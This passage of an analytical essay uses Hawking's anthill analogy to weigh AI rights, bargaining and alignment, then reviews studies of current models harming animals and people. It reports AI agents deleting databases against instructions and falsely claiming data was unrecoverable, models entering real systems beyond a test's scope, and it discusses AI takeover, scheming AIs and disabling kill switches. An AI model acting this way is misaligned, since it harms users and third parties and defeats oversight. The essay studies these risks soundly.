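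People could make this harder. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. This would hurt an AI badly, while people could manage with older computers. In terms of the first table, it would raise the share that a war destroys, and therefore the most that people could hope to get. But the system would also give the AI a reason to disable it first, and people might set it off by accident.

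An AI that could win a conflict with humans might still find them worth employing, depending on which resource it lacked. If it lacked chips, it might pay people to look after its servers, because people don't need advanced chips to live. If it lacked energy, Salib and Goldstein write, it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power production and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable AI would end the shortage by inventing fusion reactors. That would solve only part of the problem, because enough reactors would produce a dangerous amount of waste heat.

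*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) is more optimistic. It argues that people's ability to withhold what they produce would discourage a superintelligence from stealing, and that a somewhat patient one would trade with them even if it was misaligned, far stronger and beyond the reach of any court. But the paper applies the same logic to slavery, since a rational slave owner also leaves the slaves enough to remain productive. By this argument, people who produce something the AI wants would have some protection, but they could still lose their freedom. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) states the opposite view in its title.

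Other AIs might be able to enforce contracts that human courts could not. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that superintelligent AIs would benefit from a shared contract that protected them from each other and from people. If so, they would have their own reasons to enforce it. This seems the most promising way to get a court that a superintelligence couldn't ignore, but it would also leave people dependent on a bargain among AIs.

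### Bargains that leave people out

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson compared living alongside far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the locals to be law-abiding enough to respect their property. The question is why AIs would keep respecting the property of people they didn't need.

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* argues that AIs' fear of one another could deter them from robbing people. If AIs own property under the same laws as people, an AI that helps to rob people shows other AIs that property is not secure, and a newer model might later rob it too. Assadi acknowledges that this deters AIs only if they would lose more than they gained by changing the rules. They might, for example, recognise property rights only for beings with superhuman skill at coordinating, or only for AIs.

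AIs could easily agree on a rule that only AIs can own property, since each would know that the rule protected it. Filan (2026), in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, discusses one human precedent, the British settlers in Tasmania, who respected one another's land titles while taking the island from the people who already lived there. Taking the island did not make the settlers' own titles less secure.

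One difference between AIs and the settlers supports Assadi's argument: an AI can expect to become obsolete, so it might want a general rule that protects the obsolete, whereas a settler had no reason to fear becoming a Tasmanian. But a rule that covered only retired AIs would also give it this protection.

### Giving AIs more to fight with

An AI that can earn money can also buy chips, weapons and political influence. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could help a moderately powerful AI become powerful enough that it no longer needs peace. To prevent this, they would forbid AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight, to buy weapons or to invest in political influence, and would require them to disclose how they use their computing power. They would deny AIs a general right to privacy. They would also deny them a right to reproduce, because AIs can copy themselves so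 easily that they could soon outnumber people.

Letting AIs own property would make these rules easier to enforce. An AI that already expects its owner to delete it has nothing to lose by breaking the law, but a court can fine an AI that owns something. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that prison might not affect an AI the way it is supposed to affect people, so courts may have to rely heavily on fines. Salib and Goldstein want the penalties to depend on how much a violation helps the AI gain power, since a violation such as buying a weapon may harm nobody until much later.

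They also argue that rights can't make war more likely, because a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway. That follows from their payoffs, but it is one of the least certain parts of the argument. Such an AI might decide an attack was too risky, or people might keep it in check with close monitoring. In either case the money would add to the danger. Salib told Filan that controlling an AI so that it does only what its owner wants counts as an attack in his model, though he would allow monitoring to catch theft or violence.

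### Deals while people are still ahead

People have the most leverage over AIs that are too weak to take over. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, suggests paying such AIs, if they turn out to be misaligned, to help make later, more dangerous ones safe. (A "schemer" is an AI that secretly works against the people in charge of it.) Without a deal, the AI probably can't take over and its developers will probably retrain or replace it, so a fairly modest offer might be enough.

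The main difficulty is that the AI has little reason to believe the offer. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* observes that people have a great deal of control over what an AI sees. This control gives people leverage, but it also means the AI may be unable to tell a real promise from a test its developers set up to see whether it will confess.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* treats this problem as more tractable than others have thought, but raises another. Its author is less than 80% confident that there will be a large and clearly recognisable range of deals that both sides would accept. An AI might have nothing to gain from talking to people if it wanted something that would require a great sacrifice from them, or if it had little useful information to reveal.

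### How long the leverage lasts

AI probably won't stop needing people all at once. Research could be among the first things it takes over, since much of it happens on computers, but a chip design is useless without a factory to make the chip. An AI that ran the factories and power stations would still need people to fix what broke, until robots could do it. Salib and Goldstein note that people are still far better at handling awkward physical objects such as laundry, but they don't expect this general advantage to last long. Once robots can build and repair the machines that AI depends on, including other robots, AI might lose very little if everyone went on strike.

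People's leverage could disappear well before AI did all the work. An AI that wanted to do without people would need only enough automated industry to keep itself running while it built the rest. That industry might be a small part of the world economy, so most people could still have jobs when AI stopped needing them.

People may also be unable to use the leverage they have. In Salib and Goldstein's game, humanity is a single player that can decide to withhold its cooperation. In reality, cutting off an AI's electricity works only if nearly every supplier joins in, because an AI with money can buy from the rest. A company that automates a power station keeps all the savings but bears only a small part of the lost bargaining power, which is shared among eight billion people. People could therefore give up most of their leverage before any AI could take it, through decisions that each made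 sense for the company making them.

The power to refuse permission, by contrast, doesn't depend on skill. Someone who is worse than an AI at everything can still have the legal right to say no, or hold the key to the building where it runs. But people could very easily give this power away, and some proposals for peace would do so by law. *Against Coercion* would give an AI inalienable ownership of its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and of the computing resources it needs to exist.

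Some experts worry that AI rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights often conflict, and that due process could also settle conflicts between people and AIs. This would work for an AI that was willing to wait for a ruling, but people would need the power to switch off an unwilling one first and hold the hearing afterwards.

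Salib and Goldstein are not very worried that granting rights too early could be a mistake that people couldn't reverse. If some AIs tried to take over and failed, they expect people to unite against AIs regardless of any legal rights AIs had. That is plausible after a violent attack, but a gradual handover might include no event frightening enough to unite people, or such an event might come only when people had little left to withhold. This answer is also in tension with the purpose of the rights, which is to reassure AIs that people will keep their promises. The more easily people can cancel the rights in an emergency, the less reassuring they are.

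## If ants had designed people

Rights, contracts and threats all leave the AI's goals unchanged. But the companies that train AI systems try to shape what those systems care about, whereas no ant had any say in what Hawking's engineer cares about. If people could make an AI want them to flourish, it might matter less that they will one day have nothing to bargain with.

A commenter raised this objection in a forum discussion after a newcomer to the subject asked why the ants in this story think they have any hope of reining in something so much more powerful. The most important difference, the commenter replied, is that ants didn't design our brains. Suppose they had, and had made people find ants as lovable as puppies and find hurting one as painful as touching a hot stove. People might still kill some ants when absolutely necessary, but mostly they would leave the ants alone.

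The newcomer answered that when the gap is this large, it hardly matters who designed whom. The newcomer predicted that if a colony arranged itself into English words saying it was good and asking not to be hurt, people would talk about it for a few weeks, Netflix would make a dating show with an ant as the bachelor, and everyone would then carry on as before.

That is probably right about people as they are, but it doesn't answer the objection, in which the ants chose people's feelings in advance. Ants that spell out a message are pleading with people whose feelings are already fixed. The commenter doesn't dispute the engineer's power, only the third premise of Hawking's story, that the ants' welfare has no weight in the engineer's plans.

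### Whether the affection would last

The newcomer's better question was why such an intelligent AI couldn't examine and change the values people gave it. Another participant gave the usual answer, that the AI would judge any change by the values it already had. In the same way, someone who loves ants would refuse a pill that would make her happy to drown them.

Tegmark (2014) was less sure of this in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a year before he told his own version of the anthill story. He grants that few people would accept a brain implant that raised their IQ but made them want to kill their loved ones. Yet children don't keep all their goals as they grow up and become more intelligent. He describes two ways in which a goal could fail as an AI came to understand more. The goal might turn out to be meaningless, as when an AI told to get as many human souls as possible into heaven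 starts by encouraging church attendance, then learns enough about the brain to conclude that there are no souls. Or the AI might understand its goal perfectly well and avoid fulfilling it, as people routinely do when they use contraceptives, even though evolution shaped them to pass on their genes.

Tegmark also explains why people feel free to do this. Evolution gave them a desire for sex as a stand-in for the genetic goal of reproducing, and they are loyal to the desire rather than the goal. Better technology later let them satisfy the desire without having children.

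The commenter's ants could easily make the same mistake. People find puppies lovable, but they have bred some dogs to have appealing flat faces that make it hard for them to breathe. If hurting an ant felt like touching a hot stove, an engineer would have a reason to protect ants, but also a reason not to find out whether there are any under the reservoir. The ants would have to make people care about ants themselves, not just about the feelings ants usually cause.

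AI developers have one advantage over evolution here. Our early ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not make them want it. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about human welfare before its developers start to shape its behaviour, so the right concept is at least available. Experiments are needed to find out whether training attaches the model's goals to that concept.

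The best-known proposal of this kind came in August 2025 from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and wants AI to have maternal instincts. According to Fortune (2025), he knows of just one case in which a less intelligent party controls a more intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby". He expects most AIs with maternal instincts to want to keep them, because they wouldn't want us to die. Entrepreneur reports that he didn't know how to build such instincts.

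A baby has limited control over its mother, though. It cries, and she decides whether it is hungry or ill. She takes it for injections that it would refuse if it could. This usually works out well for the baby, partly because she was once a baby herself and has a good idea of what it will want when it grows up. An AI would have no memory of being human, and people would not grow up into AIs.

### Seven ways to serve a colony

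Even if ants could make people want anything, and those wants would last, the ants would still have to decide what to make people want. Conitzer discusses this choice in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli (2026). He sets aside whether alignment is technically possible and whether an AI would obey. He worries that a superintelligence would have options that people could never have thought of. Nobody can give an example of such an option, because any example would be something a person had thought of, so he writes about ants and people instead.

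He judges success by the ants' own concepts. People have to do what the ants would want, which may not be what people think is good for ants. He rules out upgrading the ants' brains. He writes seven short memoirs, each in the voice of a person who serves the ants under a different arrangement.

In the first memoir, people build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters with great satisfaction. When the ants start dying in large numbers for no obvious reason, the people carry on with their tasks and aren't especially troubled. Their goals cover only jobs that ants can conceive of, which don't include medical research.

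The people in the second memoir may do whatever earns them satisfaction, and they get it from killing anteaters near a colony. So they farm anteaters on much of the land, drop them beside anthills and spear them. Sometimes the anteater eats a lot of ants first, which makes the people genuinely sad, but the ants would still be better off without them.

A made-up example illustrates why the sadness doesn't help. Suppose each kill gives people 10 units of satisfaction, but in one release out of five the anteater gets to the ants first, which causes 20 units of sadness. The average release is then worth 10 − 20/5 = 6 units, so people keep releasing anteaters. More than 50 units of sadness would make the farms not worth running. But people could then put up a fence that let only one anteater in a hundred reach the colony, and the sadness would have to exceed 1,000 units to stop them. The ants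 can't choose the right amount of sadness without knowing about farms and fences.

This resembles the familiar story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. But Conitzer stresses that while people can see what went wrong with the paperclip AI's instructions, the ants could not have predicted the anteater farms and wouldn't understand them even afterwards.

One response is to let people think freely but restrict what they do. Conitzer tries three such restrictions, each time with a fungus that is killing the colonies:

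- In the third memoir, people may study the world in their spare time, but their work for the ants stays the same. They identify the fungus quickly and do nothing about it. Once many colonies have collapsed, they have more time for study. Conitzer thinks this could happen if people learned their duties by copying demonstrations, or if the ants forbade any action based on a theory that ants can't understand.
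- In the fourth, people may only give information. They manage to tell the ants where food and predators are, but can't explain infection. This corresponds to proposals for an AI that answers questions and never acts.
- In the fifth, people may act on their theories, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They steer infected ants away from the nest. An antifungal treatment is too far beyond anything ants understand, so it is forbidden, and many colonies die.

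The sixth memoir removes most of the restrictions. People may do anything they like as long as they leave certain "sacred" things alone, above all the anthill. They fill Mars with laboratories, spread across the galaxy, guard the Earth against meteorites and plan to move it as the Sun ages. The ants are very safe and unaware of all this. Conitzer thinks some readers might accept this version, but he has doubts about devoting the whole universe to protecting one species on one planet. He points out that the ants might have liked to live on other planets too, even in slightly different anthills, but under this rule no one can find out. The rule also assumes that each sacred concept matches something real, so it would run into Tegmark's problem if the ants held their souls sacred.

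In the last memoir, people try to work out what ants would want if they understood what people understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences gave up asking the ants long ago and now interprets their behaviour. It has decided, after some controversy, that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. The narrator is a junior engineer on the ant spaceships.

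AI researchers have seriously proposed similar designs, in which an AI starts out uncertain about what people want and learns it from what they do. Yudkowsky once went further and suggested that an AI pursue what practically all people would agree on if they were fully informed. Conitzer suspects there may be no answer to what fully informed ants would want, because an ant that understood spaceships would no longer be much like an ant. If the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own view of what is good for ants more than the ants' view.

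Conitzer finds none of the seven arrangements completely satisfactory, though he accepts that ants, or people, might settle for one of them. He doesn't claim to have covered every possibility, and he would be very interested in a form of alignment that avoided all these problems.

Conitzer himself thinks that aligning a real superintelligence means facing some of the hardest problems in philosophy. One is whether there are facts about right and wrong that hold whatever anyone thinks. If there are, a superintelligence is more likely than we are to discover them, and people could leave more of the details to it. They might not like what it discovered, though. Conitzer imagines that the right thing to do might be to let humanity die out gradually and fill the universe with a society of lizards. If there are no such facts, a superintelligence would have no basis outside its instructions for correcting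 a mistake in them.

Conitzer suggests that the problem may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that solving it really well would require solving all of philosophy. The term comes from computer science, where people usually stop looking for a fast, exact method once they learn that a problem is NP-complete. They still look for methods that work reasonably well, because many of those problems matter in practice, and he thinks people should treat alignment the same way.

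### Which AI researchers have in mind

Many talented people work on methods that resemble the failed arrangements, and Conitzer doesn't think they are all confused. He suspects that many of them, even when they say "superintelligence", are picturing an AI whose advantage over people is much smaller than people's advantage over ants. He considers five possibilities.

The first possibility is that there is "not much further to go". An AI might understand every subject about as well as a gifted person could understand one subject after a lifetime of study. People could then still make useful judgements about its plans, given enough time and help. This might be true because human intelligence is already near a peak, but Conitzer finds that implausible because humans appeared so recently. He finds it more plausible that language and culture let people keep learning indefinitely. However, this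 requires that nothing important is permanently beyond human understanding, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. After a century of quantum physics, people can predict the results of experiments but still have little intuitive grasp of the theory.

Conitzer (2026) develops this last point in a later article, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, by imagining an alien with poor intuitions about ordinary mechanics. The alien could predict the result of any experiment with moving objects and still be unable to conceive of the wheel. Similarly, people who can do the calculations of quantum physics may be missing inventions that a better intuition would suggest. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks being able to follow every step is enough.

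Conitzer thinks an AI with "special abilities" is more realistic, one that might be vastly better than people at a few things, such as engineering organisms, and worse at others. Such an AI could kill everyone by accident or on somebody's orders, even if it couldn't keep itself running for a year afterwards. The AI of 2026, which writes great proofs but does mediocre freelance work, looks more like this kind of AI than like a human among ants. Alignment methods that would fail for a superintelligence might work well for it.

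Another possibility is "shallow imitation", in which an AI copies human behaviour well enough to be dangerous without understanding much. It might still be unable to make real conceptual breakthroughs in science, though the mathematics of autumn 2026 makes this harder to believe. A fourth kind of AI is not superintelligent but could build an AI that is. People might want its help with alignment, but it would know little more than they do about how things look to a superintelligence.

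In the last case, an AI is far more intelligent than people but has no way of knowing what being human feels like, just as a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room doesn't know what red looks like. People might be able to tell it something it couldn't work out for itself. Conitzer says the ant analogy is especially strained here, because people have experiences and the AI might have none.

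His later article gives some anecdotal support for this diagnosis. In October 2026 he joined a working group at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, to list the conditions under which it would make sense to let AI systems design their own successors. The suggestions ranged from fixing security flaws in software to deeply understanding how to align more advanced AI. One in between was to ensure that the resulting AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the members disagreed so widely because they were imagining different machines. Some pictured a stronger version of today's AI, and others an AI that runs factories and launches probes but still thinks in terms people can follow. Only a third kind, whose way of seeing the world is beyond us, would put people in the position of his ants. He doesn't know how to argue that this third kind will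 or won't arrive.

### How much is the ants' own fault

Conitzer acknowledges the analogy's weaknesses, calling it "very much broken" in one respect because ants and people both evolved, while people make AI. He doesn't explain how ants could have gained control of people, or why the people in his stories would write memoirs. He also warns that readers will naturally pity the humans, who stand for the AI, and he takes no position on whether an AI ought to be free. These problems don't matter to him because he wants to know only what an aligned world would look like.

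But ants are unusually bad at giving instructions. They have no theories, can't say what they value and can't ask questions. Some of the trouble in the memoirs may come from these defects rather than from the size of the gap. One way to check is to put human designers in the ants' place.

| What the helpers may do | What happens to the ants | What human designers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Perform set tasks | An unknown disease kills them | Ask for research into whatever is killing them |
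| Anything that brings satisfaction | People farm anteaters | Notice the extra anteaters and trace them |
| Study, without changing their work | People identify the fungus but don't treat it | Ask for a treatment |
| Give information only | The ants can't understand it | Learn enough to use much of it |
| Take familiar actions only | The antifungal is forbidden | Allow a trial on a few colonies |
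| Anything that leaves sacred things alone | The ants can never live differently | Change the list |
| Whatever a council thinks ants would want | The ants can't correct the council | State their wishes and object to rulings |

People would do better in every row. They can ask for a result without understanding how to bring it about. A Londoner in 1665 didn't know that bacteria cause plague, but he could have asked for a cure and seen whether the neighbours who took it survived. People also care how others make decisions for them. For example, they want to be consulted first and to be able to change their minds. These wishes apply even to plans nobody has thought of yet. So much of the failure, especially in the first five memoirs, comes from the ants.

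The remaining problem is still serious, because nearly everything in the right-hand column requires people to judge a plan by its results. That works best when the results come quickly and people know what to look for. Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, and the last country to sell it for ordinary cars stopped in 2021. Its inventors were no more intelligent than the people it harmed, and doctors had warned about lead from the start. A harm that people lacked the concepts to understand would presumably be even harder to notice.

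Even though people are better at giving instructions, they also face a choice. They can restrict an AI to actions they understand, and lose the benefits of any others. Or they can allow other actions, and lose much of their ability to tell an antifungal from an anteater farm before it is too late. Under the first option, ants would lose nearly all of medicine. People understand far more, so they would lose less, but nobody can say how much less.

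An example in Conitzer's later article separates the gap from the ants' other defects. A dog has preferences, can communicate some of them, such as whether it wants dinner or a walk first, and may have an owner who loves it, but the owner can't usefully ask it whether to move to Japan or to Turkey. Even after the move, the dog will barely understand what has happened.

The example is also slightly reassuring. The dog does well because its wishes are simple. Most of what it cares about, such as walks, food and its owner's company, exists in both countries, and a considerate owner can compare the countries without asking it. People can state their values, which makes them better designers than ants but also gives them more ways to be disappointed. They want things that depend on their theories of the world, such as justice, a meaningful life or the salvation of their souls, and it is much less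 clear what an AI should do for them if it finds those theories mistaken.

People have another advantage over the ants in the memoirs, who seem to get only one attempt. People can build an AI slightly more capable than the last, see how it behaves, and use it to help judge the next one. Each step might be small enough to understand even if the total change is too large.

Conitzer agrees that such help would be useful, but he doubts that people could leave the whole job to AI. If they did, their last alignment work would be creating the AI that took over, and any mistake in it would pass to everything that followed. If people stayed involved, they might struggle to keep up, or approve steps they didn't understand because the AI said they were safe. He expects that if experienced judges deciding on bail already tend to defer to a fairly simple program that labels a defendant "high-risk", people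 will find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI that vouches for its successor.

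## How present AI systems treat people and animals in their way

The objection that people, unlike ants, design the more powerful party depends on how well they design it, and present AI systems offer some evidence of that. These systems pursue goals with little supervision, sometimes with a weaker creature in the way. Their behavior can therefore test the third premise of Hawking's story, that the builder gives the ants' welfare no weight. It can't test the whole analogy, because none of these systems is a superintelligence.

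### Pigs, rocks and hay bales

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), the experiment most like the anthill scenario, had each of nine language models run two tractors that carry corn across a pasture to a barn. An autopilot steers, but when an animal blocks the route, the tractor stops and the model can drive over the animal without using extra fuel, swerve around it, or leave the pasture by a much longer route. Swerving uses 2 extra units of fuel in 73% of cases and none in 22%. The tractors carry enough fuel to bring in the whole harvest without hitting any animals.

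The pasture also contains rocks and hay bales. Hitting a rock uses up 10 units of fuel and damages the tractor, while flattening a hay bale carries no penalty. The rocks help distinguish indifference from error, because a model that misunderstood the controls would hit rocks as well as pigs. All nine models avoided practically every rock.

The models got one of two briefings. Both told them to act as though the shift were real and said the crew would earn points for crops and teamwork. One briefing added a third criterion, "morality", without defining it, and told the model to behave as a moral agent should. Neither gave points for sparing animals.

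| Model | Animals driven over, with "morality" in the briefing | Animals driven over, without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

With the first briefing, the ninth model, Claude Sonnet 5, drove over 17.8% of the animals. Its run with the second briefing isn't comparable because its reasoning was effectively switched off.

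Three models have a rate of exactly 100% in the right-hand column, so they must have driven over animals even when going around them used no extra fuel. In the example of the builder and the valley, a builder who gave the ants any weight above zero would save them if doing so required no sacrifice. Even Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem wouldn't predict the models' behavior, since running over those animals saved no fuel. DeepSeek's written reasoning fits a weight of zero quite well. It raised the possibility that the model was meant to avoid animals, noted that the briefing mentioned no penalty, and concluded that "there's no downside to driving over the pig".

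This seems to count against Christiano's argument that almost any concern for people would be enough if sparing them required little sacrifice. But the same model spared nearly every animal once the briefing mentioned morality, so it could recognise the harm and act on it. The pig was also simulated, and Brazilek and colleagues had no human players for comparison. Many people run over things in video games that they would brake for on a real road. The right-hand column shows that the models don't reliably show concern for animals when the task doesn't mention it, but it doesn't predict what they would do with real tractors.

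It is less clear why the models spared animals in the left-hand column. They may have done so to earn the points for morality, or because the word "morality" prompted them to consider consequences. GPT-5.6 Terra killed only three animals in 712 encounters and also brought in the most corn, so sparing animals hardly hindered its work. Yet the short messages it sent to its crew mostly read like traffic rules, and only 8% of those about animals gave the animal's own good as a reason. The model may spare animals without caring about them, like the German builders who move nests because the law requires it.

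The effect of the word "morality" was also fragile. Even with the moral briefing, Claude Haiku 4.5 drove over 94.3% of the animals when its reasoning was switched off, up from 4.5% with reasoning on. The briefing contained four lines about how the tractor works, left over from an earlier version of the game. When the researchers removed them, Gemini's rate fell from 38.7% to about 4%. Filler of the same length without rules had no such effect. Such lines may matter more in practice, because a real tractor's instructions would be almost entirely about how the tractor works.

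All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points. Every model drove over boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues think the models were partly protecting the farmer's property, though some of the wild animals, such as mice, are also farm pests. The models' ranking resembles the one that German law applies to ants.

In a sense, a person is also in the way, because the neighbour's corn grows closer to the barn. Every model took some of it under both briefings, and most took well over half. The moral briefing made no significant difference, perhaps because the game didn't pause for a question about the corn as it did for each animal. But the game listed the neighbour's corn among the available goals, so a model may have thought it had permission to take it.

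### Booking a bullfight

The tractor game shows the model an animal and a price, but in ordinary work an AI would often have to notice the harm by itself. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models acting as travel agents. For example, a customer asks for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, without mentioning animals, and the model searches seven options. Two involve bulls, and the other five, such as a flamenco show, don't. Each model made 156 bookings across 13 such scenarios.

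Choosing at random would avoid harming animals 65% of the time, and no model did better. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest at 64.7%, and GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 were lowest at 19%. When the researchers told the models that they worked for a company that cares about "the people, animals, and places" its trips affect, the rates rose by 17 to 77 percentage points.

Random choice is not a very fair standard, though, because the researchers deliberately made the harmful option the best match for the request. A model that did its job well would choose it more often than chance. A human travel agent might book the bullfight as well, but nobody has yet compared the models with human agents. The test is better evidence that the models put the customer's request first than that they have no concern for bulls.

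The models' choices also varied widely between activities. They avoided a swim with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They tended to avoid an activity more often when more of the public discussion about it concerned animal welfare. The result is rough, since there were only 13 scenarios, but it suggests that what a model treats as harmful depends partly on what people have already complained about, and there would be no such complaints about options nobody has thought of.

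### Clever chimpanzees

Asking models for their opinions allows a direct comparison with people. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 1,003 remarks that treat animals as things to use, such as praise for a new pigskin jacket. On average, the models classified 86% of the remarks as speciesist (discriminating by species) but judged only 34% morally wrong. They condemned fur more often than meat, as people in Western countries generally do.

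Seven models also took a questionnaire on which higher scores, up to 7, mean more speciesism. The models scored between 1.8 and 3.3, while about 1,100 Americans had averaged 3.6. But when the models had to choose which of two sinking boats to save, they favoured people more strongly than human adults did, nearly always choosing one person over a hundred dogs or pigs.

A third test, in which a human and a chimpanzee are dying and there is medicine for only one, is less reassuring for people. American participants favoured the human regardless of the patients' mental abilities. The seven models had no preference when the abilities were equal, and five of them chose the chimpanzee when it was more capable.

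Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models value mental capacity more than species. If so, the models' preference for people over pigs would not apply in a conflict between people and a superintelligence, because people would be less capable. The result may not reflect the models' underlying values, since the question drew attention to mental capacity and might have led them to treat it as what mattered. The models had probably also seen the questionnaires during training, which makes their good scores less impressive.

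These tests hardly cover ants or other insects. The tractor game has mice and opossums but no insects, and the travel test uses only mammals and birds. An exception is ANIMA, whose 26 questions include a request for advice on a protein bar made from crickets. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) explains that a model that refuses to discuss animals scores badly on ANIMA. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* presents ANIMA as a replacement for the 2025 Animal Harm Benchmark, whose questions were sometimes obviously part of a test. But ANIMA's overall score combines insects with everything else, so it remains unclear how much weight today's models would give to an anthill.

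### Deleted databases

The best-known harm that AI agents have done outside the laboratory has been to people's data. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. The agent then told him, wrongly, that nobody could restore the data.

More cases followed in 2026. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes an agent in the coding tool Cursor that deleted the database in nine seconds and then apologised. In July, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test version, and backups saved only part of the data, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly erased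 a finished season.

In most of these stories, the agent resembles an excavator driver who didn't see the nest, though people sometimes tell them as if it were Hawking's engineer, who knows about the anthill and floods it anyway. Claude Opus 5 apparently didn't know that the database was live. In another case, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* names Claude Code as the agent allegedly responsible, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to links that make a folder stored in one place appear in another. A program that deletes what seems to be a local copy can therefore delete the original. The Replit case is harder to excuse because Lemkin's instruction was clear, though an agent can also lose track of a clear instruction. The agents' apologies don't help to establish what went wrong, since a model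 can write a good apology whatever caused the damage.

Error and indifference are not completely separate, however, because someone who cares about a nest looks for it before digging. Suppose an action has a chance *p* of destroying something worth *H* to its owner, and the agent gives the owner's loss a weight *w*, where 1 means that it counts the loss in full. A check that would prevent the loss is worth making if it costs less than

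*w* × *p* × *H*.

If the database is worth $100,000 and the chance of deleting it is one in a thousand, the agent should be willing to spend up to $100 on checking when *w* is 1. An agent that won't spend even $1 either thinks the chance is below one in 100,000 or gives the owner's loss less than a hundredth of its proper weight. An outside observer could not tell which. An agent with a weight of zero would never check for the owner's sake, and the resulting deletions would look like accidents.

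Experiments now record such damage systematically. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for an agent that completes a harmless task but causes unintended harm along the way, for example by deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. The anthill story has the same structure, since the dam works as intended but floods the anthill. A user who sees that the task is finished may not look for the damage.

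*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures something similar in office work. Eleven models each attempted 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, which contained traps such as an unclear request or a temptation to do more than the user had asked. The agents did something unauthorised in 15.2% of runs overall, 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks and 8.4% of runs on the others. Ambiguity accounts for a little under half of these failures, since the overall rate would have been 8.4% if the ambiguous tasks had been no worse than the rest.

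Better instructions might prevent that part. The remaining 8.4% includes plain mistakes, such as changing the wrong record, so it is only an upper limit on indifference in these tasks. The models completed about the same share of the work, but their failure rates differed by a factor of 4.7. Training therefore seems able to reduce the harm without making the agents less useful, which is somewhat more encouraging than the tractor game results.

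It is harder to say how often this happens in real companies. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, and a count of cases means little without the number of times agents did the same work safely.

### Other people's computers

The deleted files mostly belonged to people who had chosen to use the agent. People who had nothing to do with the project would be a closer parallel to the ants, and several security tests in 2026 harmed such people.

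Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had given it real access. These look like cases of mistaken belief. Someone who thinks a building is a film set may knock down a wall without being indifferent to the family inside, although one might expect him to stop on hearing voices. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

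The second set of incidents is more worrying. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. This time the testers had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

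A configuration error doesn't explain those nine runs, though the model could still have mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. These runs are probably the closest parallel so far to Musk's road builders, because the model had a goal, the people affected had no part in the test, and nobody suggests that it disliked them. But the test measured hacking ability with the usual safeguards switched off, so one can't take 9 in 43 as the rate for ordinary use.

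### What developers ask for

Developers do not set out to build indifferent machines. Anthropic trains Claude with a constitution, a document describing the values it wants the model to have. According to Faunalytics, the version for Claude Opus 4.6 includes an explicit instruction about not harming non-human animals. Opus 4.6 scored best on ANIMA, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, scored worst. The group behind ANIMA thinks the instruction caused the improvement, which is plausible, but much else may have changed between the two models.

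The same group, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, also took part in the tractor and travel experiments. It found that training a small Llama model on 3,000 artificial documents raised its score from 0.555 to 0.723, moving it from the bottom of the ranking to the top. The group had a stake in that result because it wants developers to train AI to be more compassionate, but the result suggests that a developer could make a model show more concern for animals with fairly little training data. Models ranked similarly on a companion test about humans, aliens and digital minds, so some of this concern may extend to other weak parties, including people.

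The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists "risk to non-human welfare" among the systemic risks that developers should consider. Brazilek and colleagues note that the code doesn't require any particular test.

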